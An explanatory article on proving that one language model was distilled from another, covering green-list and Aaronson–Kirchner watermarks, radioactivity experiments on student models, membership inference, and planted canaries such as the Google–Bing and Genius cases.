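# Using watermarks and planted outputs to prove that one AI model was trained on another's text

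## What has to be proved, and what is a text watermark?

Distillation is the training of one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, output text, which anyone who can put questions to the teacher can collect. Distillation is attractive because it costs a fraction of what the teacher's original training did, according to *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026). Developers use it routinely, but disputes arise when the teacher belongs to a competitor whose terms of service forbid distillation. Xu and colleagues say the parties to these disputes have lacked statistically grounded evidence.

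The owner of a teacher model can prepare for a dispute by marking the model's text before customers receive it. The owner can then test a suspect model for the mark. The best-known mark is the watermark, a slight statistical bias in the teacher's word choices that depends on a secret number.

### Tokens, fine-tuning and distillation

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 or more. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. If token k has logit l_k, its probability is exp(l_k) / Σ_j exp(l_j), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

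If only four tokens could follow "The soup tastes", the model might give "good" a probability of 40%, "salty" 30%, "bland" 20% and "wonderful" 10%.

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that the token that actually came next at each point in the training text becomes more probable there. Fine-tuning continues this process on a model that already works, using a smaller, more specific collection of text. If that collection consists of a teacher's answers, and the teacher wrote "The soup tastes bland" more often than the student would have, fine-tuning might raise the student's probability for "bland" from 20% to 25%. Distillation does this on a large scale. The student gets better at answering questions because good answers become more probable, but it also picks up the teacher's incidental habits, which a test for distillation can look for.

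### Querying, keeping and training

An accusation of distillation combines three claims: someone queried the teacher, someone kept the answers, and someone trained a particular model on them. The teacher's owner has account logs of who sent which questions and when, and these can be strong evidence of querying. But the logs don't show what happened to the answers after they were delivered. A customer who sent a hundred thousand questions may have been benchmarking the teacher against its own product, or may simply have wanted the answers. The evidence of what the customer stored is on the customer's disks, and only the customer's records or the resulting model can show whether training followed.

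A developer can also train a model on a teacher's text without ever querying the teacher. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) point out in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that people hired to write training examples sometimes have ChatGPT write them, so a developer who pays for human writing can train on a teacher's text without knowing it. A developer might also scrape answers that other people posted on the web. Finding a teacher's mark in a model is therefore evidence that the teacher's text was in the training data, but it doesn't show who obtained the text from the teacher or whether anyone meant to use it.

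### The green-list watermark

The word "watermark" comes from papermaking. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025) describes how, in thirteenth-century Italy, the wire mesh of the mould left the wet sheet thinner in places, making a pattern that showed when someone held the paper up to the light. A digital watermark likewise hides information about an object inside the object, where people overlook it but an algorithm can find it. In text, the mark can lie in which word the model picks when several would do, so it needs no hidden characters.

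The scheme on which most of the later work builds comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. In the version with a secret key, the program does the following before it writes each token:

1. It takes the last few tokens of the text (the watermark window) and a secret number (the key) and puts both through a hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input.
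2. With that number as a seed, a random number generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a fraction γ (gamma) of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
3. The program adds a constant δ (delta) to the logit of every green token and leaves the red ones alone.
4. It applies the softmax and draws the next token as usual.

Back to the soup. With γ = 0.25 and four tokens, one token is green; say it is "bland". Adding δ = 2 to a logit multiplies that token's weight by e², about 7.4, before the softmax makes everything sum to one again. "Bland" rises from 20% to 65%, and "good" falls from 40% to 18%. After other preceding words, or under another key, the favourite would be a different token, so the teacher acquires no general fondness for "bland" that a reader might notice. (With a real vocabulary the green list holds thousands of tokens, and there is usually a sensible word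 among them.)

The bias has almost no effect when the model is nearly certain of the next token. After "Barack", for example, the next token is almost certainly "Obama". If "Obama" has a probability of 99.9% and happens to be red, the bias raises the combined probability of all the green alternatives from at most 0.1% to about 0.7%. This avoids the absurdities that would result from a stricter variant that forbids red tokens altogether, but it also means that predictable text carries little of the mark. The failures that Kirchenbauer and colleagues show are passages that the model had memorised and strings of dates and times.

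A larger δ strengthens the watermark but makes the writing worse. A window of one token lets an outsider work out part of the green lists by tabulating which words follow which in the teacher's text. A wide window prevents this, but changing a single token scrambles the lists for every token whose window includes it, so light editing damages the watermark more. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a window of two or three tokens for the plain version of the scheme.

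### Counting green tokens

To detect the watermark, a tester needs the key and the hashing rule but not access to the teacher. The tester rebuilds the green list at each position in the text and counts how many tokens are on the list for their position.

In a text of 100 tokens with γ = 0.25, a writer who doesn't know the key will choose green tokens a quarter of the time by chance. The tester therefore expects 25 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 4.33. The result is usually summarized by the z-score, the distance from the expected count in standard deviations. If the count is 50, the z-score is (50 − 25) / 4.33, or about 5.8.

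To measure how surprising that is, statisticians start from a null hypothesis, the ordinary explanation that the tester hopes to rule out. Here, the null hypothesis is that whoever produced the text had no knowledge of the green lists. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The binomial distribution, which describes counts of this kind, gives a probability of about 7 in 100 million for 50 or more green tokens out of 100, and 15% for 30 or more, which is too high to count as evidence.

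A p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so it cannot be the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A p-value of 0.5 is an unremarkable result. Sander and colleagues describe it as a result equally likely with and without the mark, which is more than the definition supports.

The amount of text matters as much as the size of the bias. The p-value is about 36% if 27 out of 100 tokens are green, but only a few in a million if 2,700 out of 10,000 are. So a tester with enough text can, in principle, detect even a faint mark.

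The p-value can come out too small for two reasons. First, calculating it from the z-score relies on a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate in the far tail. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give an example of 36 tokens with 28 green, where chance predicts 9, and report a p-value of 6 in 100 trillion. An exact binomial calculation gives about 5 in 100 billion, which is still tiny but nearly a thousand times larger. Second, repeated phrases can inflate the count. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an article that repeats the name fifty times gets fifty green tokens from a single coincidence. The remedy is to count each combination of window and token only once.

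The method works well on ordinary text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had a small open model write passages of about 200 tokens with γ = 0.25, and called a passage watermarked if its z-score exceeded 4, a threshold that should wrongly flag about 3 human texts in 100,000. They caught 99.4% of the watermarked passages with δ = 2, but only 73% with δ = 1. They reported no false alarms at these settings, but about 500 passages per setting are too few to confirm a rate of 3 in 100,000, so that figure rests on the mathematics of the random lists.

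Scott Aaronson and Hendrik Kirchner proposed a different design, which leaves the probabilities unchanged and uses the key to choose each token. As Sander and colleagues describe it, the key and the window generate a random number R between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary, and the program picks the token with the largest R^(1/p), where p is the token's ordinary probability. If the numbers for the soup are 0.50 for "good", 0.90 for "salty", 0.60 for "bland" and 0.95 for "wonderful", the values of R^(1/p) are 0.18, 0.70, 0.08 and 0.60, and the program writes "salty". Averaged over all possible keys, each token is still chosen with exactly its ordinary probability, but the chosen tokens tend to have a high R. The tester regenerates R for every token in a text and adds up −ln(1 − R), which averages 1 per token in unmarked text and more than 1 in marked text.

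### Four situations for the tester

So far, the tester has been examining a text. When the tester examines a model instead, the null hypothesis changes. In Xu and colleagues' version, the student's output is independent of the key used to watermark the teacher's text. The tester can also choose what to feed the model, and how much they can learn depends on two kinds of access.

The test depends partly on the tester's access to the student model. Access is open if the tester can read the student's token probabilities, either because the developer has published the model or because the tester has obtained it through legitimate channels. It is closed if the tester can only send prompts and read the replies, as with most commercial chatbots. With open access, the tester takes many contexts and, for each one, adds up the probabilities that the student gives to all the tokens on the green list.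 With closed access, the tester sees only whether each returned token is green, and so needs more tokens to detect the same bias toward green tokens.

The other is access to the training data. Sander and colleagues call a test supervised if the teacher's owner has a record of the outputs that the suspect model may have been trained on. Such a record seldom matches the training data exactly. Suppose the teacher gave a million answers to one account, and 20,000 of them are among the 200,000 texts used to fine-tune the student. The degree of supervision is then 2%, the share of the recorded answers that the student's developer used. This differs from the teacher's share of the fine-tuning data, which is 10%. If the developer used accounts that nobody can link to it, the degree of supervision is practically zero and the test is unsupervised. Sander and colleagues regard this as the most realistic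 case.

| | Open access (token probabilities) | Closed access (replies only) |
|---|---|---|
| **Supervised** (a record of served answers) | Run the recorded answers through the student and read its probabilities | Send the recorded questions and count green tokens in the replies |
| **Unsupervised** (no usable record) | Run fresh marked text from the teacher through the student and read its probabilities | Send new questions of a similar kind and count green tokens in the replies |

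Whether a student picks up enough of the bias for these measurements to find anything is a matter for experiment.

### Membership inference

Membership inference is an older technique that needs no mark. It guesses whether a text was in a model's training data from the model's loss on that text, which measures how improbable the text is under the model. It is a weak substitute for a watermark because the tester must already have the candidate text, and because the guesses are often little better than chance on large models.

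The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen text from outside the training data. Random guessing gives 0.5. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested five methods on models of up to 12 billion parameters and found AUCs below 0.6, except on computer code. One reason is that developers usually train on their main data only about once, which leaves little trace of any single text. Another is that unseen text often overlaps with the training data. In Wikipedia articles held back from training, a third of all seven-word sequences also appeared in the training data.

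Better methods have helped somewhat. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used one of the strongest known attacks, which requires training many comparison models (128 for each attack in their main experiments). The AUC still stayed below 0.7 under ordinary training conditions. A detector from Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, needs less computation and averages 0.70 on one benchmark and 0.63 on another. Both benchmarks take their seen and unseen texts from different periods, which probably inflates its scores, since the detector may be picking up a text's date rather than its presence in the training data.

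These results concern the first, general stage of training. Fine-tuning often goes over the same texts several times, and Duan and colleagues found that membership inference improves with every pass. It can therefore work for distillation in one of the four situations, where there is open access and a record of the served answers. Sander and colleagues obtained strong results there when the student had trained on more than about 2% of the record, but the method failed below that share. Without a record, there is nothing to compare.

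Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, raise a problem that better detectors would not solve. To convince a judge, the accuser must show how rarely the method would flag an innocent model, meaning one not trained on the disputed text. That requires knowing how the accused model would have behaved if its developer had left the text out. Outsiders do not know the rest of the training data, and retraining a large model to find out is prohibitively expensive. A watermark avoids this problem because its owner draws the key at random, which makes it possible to calculate how often an innocent model would favour the green lists by chance without training a second model.

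## Does a watermark survive into a model trained on the marked text?

A watermark can survive into a model trained on the marked text. In several published experiments, student models trained on such text slightly favoured the green tokens in their own output, and a tester with the key could measure the preference. The trace is much fainter than the watermark in the training text, so finding it takes a purpose-built test and often hundreds of thousands of tokens.

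Researchers call marked text radioactive if it leaves a detectable trace in a model trained on it. The term comes from work on images. According to Sander and colleagues, *Radioactive Data* (Sablayrolles et al., 2020) altered pictures so that any classifier (a program that sorts pictures into categories) trained on them would carry a detectable sign of it. Image generators pick up marks too. *BitMark* (2025) fine-tuned one image generator on marked images from another with the same architecture. A detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked images caught 99.7% of the fine-tuned model's images.

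*On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu et al., 2023) showed that a student model can learn the watermark in a teacher's text, according to *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (Huang, Tong and Chen, 2026). The aim was to build the watermark into the model's own parameters, because anyone who downloads a model can leave out a watermark that a separate program applies. In that work, the student's developer wants the watermark and trains the model to learn it. Sander and colleagues tested the case that arises in a dispute over distillation, where the developer has no interest in the watermark and the teacher's text may be a small part of the training data.

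### Why the trace is faint

The student's training data contains neither the key nor the green lists, only text in which some words follow some windows more often than they otherwise would. Suppose the watermark window is two tokens long and "bland" is green after "soup tastes". A student trained on enough examples of "soup tastes bland" will give "bland" more probability after those two words. But it learns nothing from them about which words are green after "stew tastes", because the hash function makes each window's list independent of all the others. The student therefore learns many separate associations, one for each window in the marked text, without learning the rule that generates the lists.

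The student learns no habit for most possible windows, because they never appear in its training set. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion windows of two tokens, and a training set of 14 million tokens can contain at most 14 million of them, or less than 1%. The coverage of ordinary language is better than that, since most of the 2.5 billion are nonsense that nobody writes. Still, when the student writes freely, many of its tokens follow windows that were not in the marked text, and those tokens are green only as often as they would be by chance.

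A tester needs much more text when few of the windows in the student's writing carry the mark. As an invented example, let γ be 0.25, and suppose that 5% of the windows carry the mark and that the student picks a green token after them 33% of the time instead of 25%. The green share over the whole text is then 25.4%, an excess of 0.4 percentage points. The number of tokens required grows with the inverse square of the excess, so a p-value of 10⁻⁵ (1 in 100,000) takes about 210,000 tokens. If the tester could score only the windows that carry the mark, the excess would be 8 percentage points and about 530 tokens would be enough. The student would have to write about 11,000 tokens to produce those 530, a twentieth of the 210,000 needed otherwise.

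### How the detector works

Running the ordinary watermark test on arbitrary text from the student model is a poor way to find traces of the watermark. Sander and colleagues' detector concentrates on contexts where the student is likely to have learned the watermark's pattern.

The tester starts with marked text from the teacher, using recorded answers if there are any. Otherwise, the tester uses new text of the kind the student probably learned from, such as English dialogues. The new text can share many windows with the student's training data even if the two have no sentence in common.

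With open access, the tester then runs the student in "reading mode". The student reads the teacher's text token by token, and at each position the tester checks whether the token it rates most probable is on the green list for the preceding tokens in that text. In "The soup tastes bland", for example, the tester checks whether the student's top prediction after "soup tastes" is green. The student then reads "bland", whatever it had predicted, and the tester moves on to the next position. Every position thus reproduces a context in which the teacher chose a marked token. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, restate the test and make explicit that only the top-ranked token counts. Each position therefore gives a yes or a no, so the number of green tokens suits a binomial distribution.

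Reading is also cheap. Sander and colleagues put a million tokens through a student in about two hours on a single graphics processor.

With closed access, the tester sends the student questions and scores its answers, which soon drift from the teacher's wording. To compensate, the tester filters the tokens, scoring one only if the window before it appears in the collected marked text. In one comparison, 1% of the student's training data was marked and the tester had a complete record of the marked text. After 75,000 scored tokens, the p-value was 10⁻¹² with the filter and 10⁻⁸ without it.

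Repetition causes more trouble here than in ordinary watermark detection, because the student reads marked text during the test. Suppose a text by the teacher contains "the soup is bland" twice, and "bland" is green after "soup is". When the student reaches the second "soup is", it will probably predict "bland" because it has just read the sentence. A model that never trained on the teacher's text would do the same. The usual remedy, counting each combination of window and token only once, doesn't prevent this.

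The detector therefore skips any window that has already occurred in the text the student is reading or, with closed access, in the question. Sander and colleagues checked this rule on a student that had not trained on marked text, for which the p-values should average 0.5. The averages were 0.46 with open access and 0.42 with closed access. Without the rule, they were 0.05 with open access and less than 10⁻³⁰ with closed access, so the closed-access test would have wrongly shown, with apparent certainty, that the student had trained on marked text.

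Once the repeats are removed, the binomial calculation from ordinary watermark detection also gives valid p-values for a student model. Some earlier watermarks lacked a test with valid p-values. The test for the synonym-swapping watermarks of He and colleagues (2022) assumes that each synonym has a fixed frequency in natural text. When Sander and colleagues ran it on 1,000 lines of unmarked instructions and answers, it gave a false positive, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹².

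### The main experiment

The teacher was Meta's Llama-2-chat-7B. Sander and colleagues repeatedly gave it a few example tasks with answers and asked for 20 more, until they had 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, or about 14 million tokens. They made one such dataset with the green-list watermark (γ = 0.25, δ = 3, a window of two tokens) and one without. At these settings, the watermark is easy to detect in the text itself. Passages of about 100 tokens gave p-values around 10⁻⁷.

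The student was Llama-1-7B, which had been trained on different data than the teacher. The researchers fine-tuned it on six mixtures of the same size, in which marked text made up 0%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% or 100%, making about three passes over each mixture.

Training on marked data did the students little harm. Their average score on four tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and programming was 15.8 with no marked data and 15.7 with only marked data. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, they scored 33.6 with no marked data, about 35 when half the data was marked, and 31.0 when all of it was. A developer would be unlikely to suspect a watermark from these scores.

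The table gives the p-values for the four combinations of access, averaged when runs were repeated. "Supervised" here means that the tester's record exactly matches the marked part of the training data.

| Access to the student | Record of served answers | Marked share of fine-tuning data | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Supervised | 1% | below 10⁻³⁰ |
| Closed | Supervised | 1% | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
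| Open | Unsupervised | 5% | below 10⁻⁵ |
| Open | Unsupervised | 10% | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Closed | Unsupervised | 10% | about 10⁻⁵ |

The open tests scored 225,000 tokens, of which 56,250 would be expected to be green by chance. A p-value of 10⁻⁵ requires only about 880 more green tokens, which raises the green share to 25.4%. Neither a reader nor a test on a few pages of text could detect so small a preference.

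The last row, which has the weakest result, represents an accuser who faces a commercial chatbot and has no usable record. That test used the 600,000 tokens that remained after filtering about 1.5 million, and collecting them took on the order of 10,000 queries. Results also varied considerably between runs. In a closely related comparison with 10% marked data, ten runs averaged about 10⁻⁵, but the least convincing one gave 0.004. Reading mode does far better with the same amount of text. At 250,000 tokens and 10% marked data, the average was 10⁻¹² with open access and 10⁻³ with closed access.

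The error bars that Sander and colleagues report come from running the test on different portions of text. They did not train several students on different data for each setting, because that would have taken too much computing. So the error bars don't show how much the trace would vary from one training run to the next.

Real records fall between the two extremes in the table, because a developer may keep only some of the answers it received. With open access and 5% marked data, Sander and colleagues diluted the record with marked text that the student had never seen. When the student had trained on a tenth of the record, the p-value was below 10⁻³⁰. It was 10⁻¹⁶ for a twentieth, 10⁻⁶·⁵ for a hundredth, and about 10⁻⁶ for a thousandth. So if the student used a hundredth of the record or less, the record gives little stronger evidence than fresh text from the teacher, but the test still works.

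### What makes the trace stronger or weaker

Sander and colleagues varied one condition at a time. To get clear differences, they trained these students entirely on marked text, so the p-values are far smaller than they would be in a realistic case. The p-values can be compared only within a row, because the rows come from different tests.

| What varied | Test | p-values |
|---|---|---|
| Window size, green-list watermark | Closed, 30,000 tokens | 1 token: 10⁻⁴⁴; 2 tokens: 10⁻¹⁰; 4 tokens: 0.04 |
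| Window size, Aaronson and Kirchner's watermark | Closed, 30,000 tokens | 1 token: 10⁻⁴⁷; 2 tokens: 10⁻¹⁸; 4 tokens: 0.002 |
| Learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) | Open, unsupervised, 10,000 tokens | 0.00001: 10⁻³²; 0.00005: 10⁻⁵⁰; 0.0001: 10⁻⁵⁸ |
| Epochs (passes over the training data) | Open, unsupervised, 10,000 tokens | 1: 10⁻²¹; 2: 10⁻²⁹; 3: 10⁻³³; 4: 10⁻³⁵ |
| Full or low-rank fine-tuning | Open, unsupervised, 10,000 tokens | Full: 10⁻³²; low-rank: 10⁻¹¹ |
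| Size of the student | Open, unsupervised, 10,000 tokens | 7 billion parameters: 10⁻³²; 13 billion: 10⁻³³ |
| Language of the test, for a student trained on marked English | Closed, 250,000 tokens | English: below 10⁻⁵⁰; four other languages: from 10⁻⁸ to 0.008 |

The window size matters most. With a window of four tokens, the trace in a student nearly vanishes, even if the student trained only on marked text. Window size hardly affects detection in the marked text itself, where 100 tokens give p-values between about 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹ at every size. Sander and colleagues offer two reasons for the difference. Short runs of words recur more often in the training data, so the student memorises them better. And the number of possible windows multiplies with every added token while the amount of marked text stays the same, so fewer of the windows in a test carry the mark. The teacher's owner faces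 a trade-off, because a shorter window also makes the watermark easier for outsiders to work out from the teacher's public answers.

The more closely the student fits the marked text, the stronger the watermark's trace. Higher learning rates and more epochs strengthen it. Low-rank fine-tuning, which saves memory by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged, weakens it. The version used here, Q-LoRA, also stores the original model in compressed form. A larger teacher made no difference, with p-values of 10⁻³¹ to 10⁻³² for teachers of 7, 13 and 65 billion parameters.

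The rest of the training data also affects the result. With 10% of the data marked, the p-value was 10⁻¹⁵ when the other 90% was unmarked text from a model and 10⁻³² when people had written it. Sander and colleagues suspect that human writing shares fewer word sequences with the marked text and so does less to overwrite the habits the model learned from it.

The language results show that the test depends heavily on guessing what the student was trained on. A student trained on English text, for example, produces few of the windows from that text when prompted in French. A tester who doesn't know the language or subject can run one test for each plausible candidate and combine the p-values with Fisher's method, which adds their logarithms and compares the total with what chance would produce. One very strong result can make the combined p-value small even if the others are weak. In this experiment,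 the combined p-value was still below 10⁻⁵⁰.

A developer may also keep training the student after distillation. Sander and colleagues took a student trained on 10% marked data and fine-tuned it again on conversations written by people. The p-value rose from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which weakened the evidence, but the trace was still easy to detect.

The trace can also carry a message. In a variant of the green-list scheme by Yoo and colleagues (2024), the watermark encodes a number, which could help to identify the customer account that received the text. An ordinary watermark cannot do this. Sander and colleagues tested numbers of 8, 16 and 32 bits and read them back from students' answers, with closed access and a full record. They recovered more bits correctly as the marked share of the training data rose, and had more difficulty with longer numbers.

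### Reasoning traces and newer watermarks

These experiments used Llama models from 2023, and the students learned from short answers. Much distillation now trains students on reasoning traces, the long working-out a model writes before it answers. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a watermark survives that kind of training.

TextSeal is a modified version of Aaronson and Kirchner's watermark. In the original, the key and the window completely determine each token, so the same question always gets the same answer and the model sometimes gets stuck in a loop. TextSeal switches randomly between two keys while writing. Its detector also gives more weight to tokens at positions where many continuations were plausible, since the mark has more influence there.

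The teacher was a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the student was Alibaba's 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-3B. The researchers chose 5,000 mathematics problems that the student could not yet solve and had the teacher work through them under each of three watermarks, all with a window of three tokens. The watermarks were TextSeal, the original Aaronson–Kirchner scheme, and SynthID, which Google uses in its Gemini models. SynthID draws many candidate tokens from the model's ordinary distribution and uses the key to pick one through a knockout tournament. The teacher also produced a fourth set of traces with no watermark.

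The researchers removed traces that were unfinished, repetitive or wrong, which left between 1,991 and 2,408 for each student. They trained each student for three epochs with low-rank fine-tuning. Distillation raised scores on a set of school-level mathematics problems from 64.5% to between 75% and 80%, whether or not the traces were watermarked.

All three marks carried over to the students. In reading mode, with 1.4 to 2.2 million scored tokens per student, the p-values were about 10⁻³⁶ for TextSeal, 10⁻²⁵ for Aaronson and Kirchner's scheme and 10⁻¹⁴ for SynthID, which is already in commercial use. The exact values deserve less trust than the overall finding, because Sander, Chang and colleagues also report 10⁻¹¹⁰ for what appears to be the same TextSeal test, without explaining the discrepancy. They also give no p-value for the student trained on unmarked traces, which would have been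 the natural check for false alarms.

TextSeal led partly because its students had more training data. The original scheme often makes the teacher loop, so the filter discarded about 60% of its traces, compared with 53% of TextSeal's. When the researchers gave every student the same amount of data, the original scheme left the strongest signal, but using it means accepting a teacher that repeats itself more.

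This test also covered the easiest of the four situations. The researchers had open access and used the same traces the student had trained on, and the student had trained on nothing else. The experiment shows that a mark can pass through reasoning traces, low-rank fine-tuning and a three-token window. It does not show how small a share of marked traces would be enough, or whether a tester without a record would find anything.

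### Which watermarks are suitable

Sander and colleagues expect any watermark that hashes the preceding tokens to be radioactive. Other designs may be radioactive too, but testing for this can be impractical. In a scheme by Kuditipudi and colleagues (2023), the key is a long sequence of numbers that the program follows from position to position. No formula gives the p-value, so a tester has to estimate it by repeating the calculation with many other keys. Sander and colleagues estimate that confirming a p-value of 10⁻¹⁰ this way would take about 10¹⁶ times as many operations as their own test.

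A tester can instead run the test on models that did not train on the marked text and see how often they score as high as the suspect. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) does this for models that several parties train jointly without pooling their data. The method works for any watermark, but it needs enough comparison models. With 100 of them, the smallest p-value a tester can support is about 1%.

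A watermark can also be easy to detect in text and yet useless for testing models. WaterMax, by Giboulot and Furon (2024), has the model write several versions of each short stretch of text and keeps the one with the most green tokens, without changing the model's probabilities. In the resulting text, the natural continuation is often green by chance, so a model never trained on marked text will still score too many green tokens just by predicting natural continuations. Fernandez and colleagues ran the radioactivity test on about 100,000 tokens of marked text with a model that had no exposure to the mark. The p-value was 0.93 for the ordinary green-list watermark, but WaterMax produced a false alarm with a p-value of one in a million.

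They also found that the choice of key matters. Unmarked text has the expected share of green tokens only on average over all possible keys. A particular key may make the tokens in some common phrases green, which can raise the green share in unmarked text from, say, 50% to 50.5%. That is harmless in a short passage, but over 225,000 tokens it would by itself produce a p-value of about one in a million. Fernandez and colleagues therefore test 50 keys on unmarked text beforehand and choose one that behaves as the theory predicts. Sander, Chang and colleagues did a similar check for TextSeal.

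### Students and teachers outside these experiments

The evidence comes mostly from a small group of researchers. Tom Sander and Pierre Fernandez worked on the 2024 experiments, the 2025 study of rewritten text and TextSeal, all of which come largely from Meta. Huang and colleagues cite work from elsewhere, by Pan and colleagues, that detects unauthorised distillation by testing whether the student has inherited the teacher's watermark. They also point out that the main drawback of all such methods is that the owner must have marked the teacher's output before the distillation.

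The largest student model in these experiments, with 13 billion parameters, carried about the same watermark trace as the 7-billion-parameter one. This is mildly encouraging for testing larger models, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

All of these students learned by imitating text. In reinforcement learning, a model instead produces its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. If a developer used the teacher only to score answers, the student would never train on the teacher's words, and a watermark in those words would have no obvious way to reach the student. More commonly, a developer might train the student to imitate the teacher first and apply reinforcement learning afterwards. The nearest evidence is the second fine-tuning on human conversations, which weakened the trace without removing it, but reinforcement learning changes a model in a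 different way, so the same may not happen there.

The teacher may be a bigger obstacle than the student. A watermark needs positions where several tokens are plausible, and Sander, Chang and colleagues observe that reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning tend to leave few of them. Computer code is especially hard to mark. Fernandez and colleagues had models of different sizes rewrite short programs with Aaronson and Kirchner's watermark. The programs rewritten by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model nearly always still worked, but the median p-value was about 0.4, so the text carried practically no mark. Smaller models sampling more randomly left a clearer mark but broke more of the programs. A tester could pool many of these short programs, but the 2024 experiments suggest that a weaker mark in the text leaves a weaker trace in the student. A student trained mainly on code from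 a teacher that seldom has several plausible tokens to choose from would probably be much harder to identify than the students in those experiments.

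## Can invented answers, rare strings or odd habits be planted and found again?

A canary is a distinctive string, false fact or habit that the owner plants in text. If it reappears in another model's output, that suggests the model was trained on the text. A canary concentrates the evidence in one feature, while a watermark spreads a faint bias over everything the teacher model writes and needs places where several words would fit. Internet companies set similar traps for each other before chatbots existed, and two of the resulting disputes became public.

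### Two precedents from web search

In 2010, Google's engineers noticed that Microsoft's Bing often listed the same top page as Google for rare misspellings, even when Bing had not corrected the spelling. Search Engine Land's *Google: Bing Is Cheating, Copying Our Search Results* describes how they set a trap by making up about 100 search terms that hardly anyone would type, such as "hiybbprqag", and forcing an unrelated page to the top of Google's results for each one. From 17 December, about 20 engineers searched for these terms at home, using Microsoft's browser with the Bing toolbar switched on, and clicked on the planted results. By 31 December, some of the planted pages had appeared in Bing for the same terms.

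Google planted a page about seating at a Los Angeles theatre as the result for "hiybbprqag". The term appeared neither on the page nor in any link to it, according to Google's account, quoted in CBS News' *Hiybbprqag?*. Google compared its planted results to "marked bills in a bank". No statistical test is needed to see that Bing was unlikely to have matched that page to the term on its own.

Only seven to nine of the 100 traps worked, and Google did not know why the others had failed. If it had set only ten, it might well have found nothing, even though Bing was using the data. Failing to find a canary is therefore weak evidence that a model was not trained on the text.

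Microsoft denied the charge, according to *Google accuses Microsoft's Bing of 'cheating, copying' search results* (Mintz, 2011). Bing's vice president, Harry Shum, said that Bing learned from the clicks of users who had agreed to share them through the toolbar, according to Discover's *Google's 'Bing Sting' Suggests Microsoft's Search Engine Plays Dirty*. His account fits everything Google found, since Google's engineers had the toolbar on and clicked on the planted pages. The trap showed that information travelled from Google's results to Bing's, but it could not settle whether to call this copying a competitor or learning from users.

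In the second case, Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics, suspected that the lyrics in Google's search results came from its pages. It alternated straight and curly apostrophes in a fixed pattern that spelled "Red Handed" in Morse code, then found the pattern in lyrics that Google displayed. Google had licensed those lyrics from LyricFind, which said that it might have unknowingly picked them up from other sites. The pattern therefore showed that the text had originated at Genius, but not how it had reached Google.

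Genius sued both companies in 2019 and lost. A federal judge ruled in 2020 that Genius's claim that they had breached its terms of service was really a copyright claim, which Genius could not bring because it did not own the lyrics. An appeals court agreed in 2022, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023. The case ended before a trial, so no court weighed the apostrophes as evidence. A developer whose complaint about distillation rests on its terms of service could face the same legal obstacle, even with strong evidence from a canary.

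### Random strings and the rank test

Google and Genius relied on common sense to rule out coincidence. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) describes a way to calculate the probability of a coincidence. Its "data watermarks" are planted strings and involve no bias in the choice of words.

The owner of a document collection generates many random strings by the same procedure, picks one at random, and adds it to the documents before publishing them. The other strings stay unused. Later, a tester measures the suspect model's loss on every string. The loss is low when the model assigns a string a high probability. If the model was trained on the documents, its loss should be lower on the planted string than on the others.

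The null hypothesis is that the model never saw the marked documents. In that case, the planted string differs from the unused ones only in having been picked at random, so each string is equally likely to have the lowest loss. If k of the N unused strings have a loss at least as low as the planted one's, the p-value is (k + 1) / (N + 1). With 999 unused strings, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1000, when the planted string has the lowest loss. If 11 unused strings match or beat it, the p-value is 12/1000, or 1.2%. Wei and colleagues instead use the share of random strings that beat the planted one, which can be zero. Adding one to both numbers avoids a p-value of zero, which would overstate the certainty that 999 comparisons can support.

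This calculation makes no assumptions about the model or the rest of its training data. Membership inference is difficult because nobody knows how the model would have scored if it hadn't been trained on the text. The unused strings solve this problem by providing that comparison.

The owner can get a p-value below 1/1000 by using more unused strings or by planting more strings. Using 999,999 unused strings would allow a p-value of one in a million, but all of them would have to be run through the model. Planting more strings takes less computation. If the owner draws three separately, each with its own 999 unused strings, a model that wasn't trained on the owner's text has a one-in-a-billion chance of ranking all three planted strings first in their groups. Wei and colleagues also report z-scores, but converting a large z-score into a p-value again relies on the unreliable bell-curve approximation.

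### How often a string has to appear

Wei and colleagues first trained small models, starting with 70 million parameters, on 100 million tokens of general text. They appended one random string to a varying number of documents. Detection improved as the number of documents rose to about 200 and then levelled off. Longer strings were also easier to detect, because the average loss over many tokens varies less from one random string to the next.

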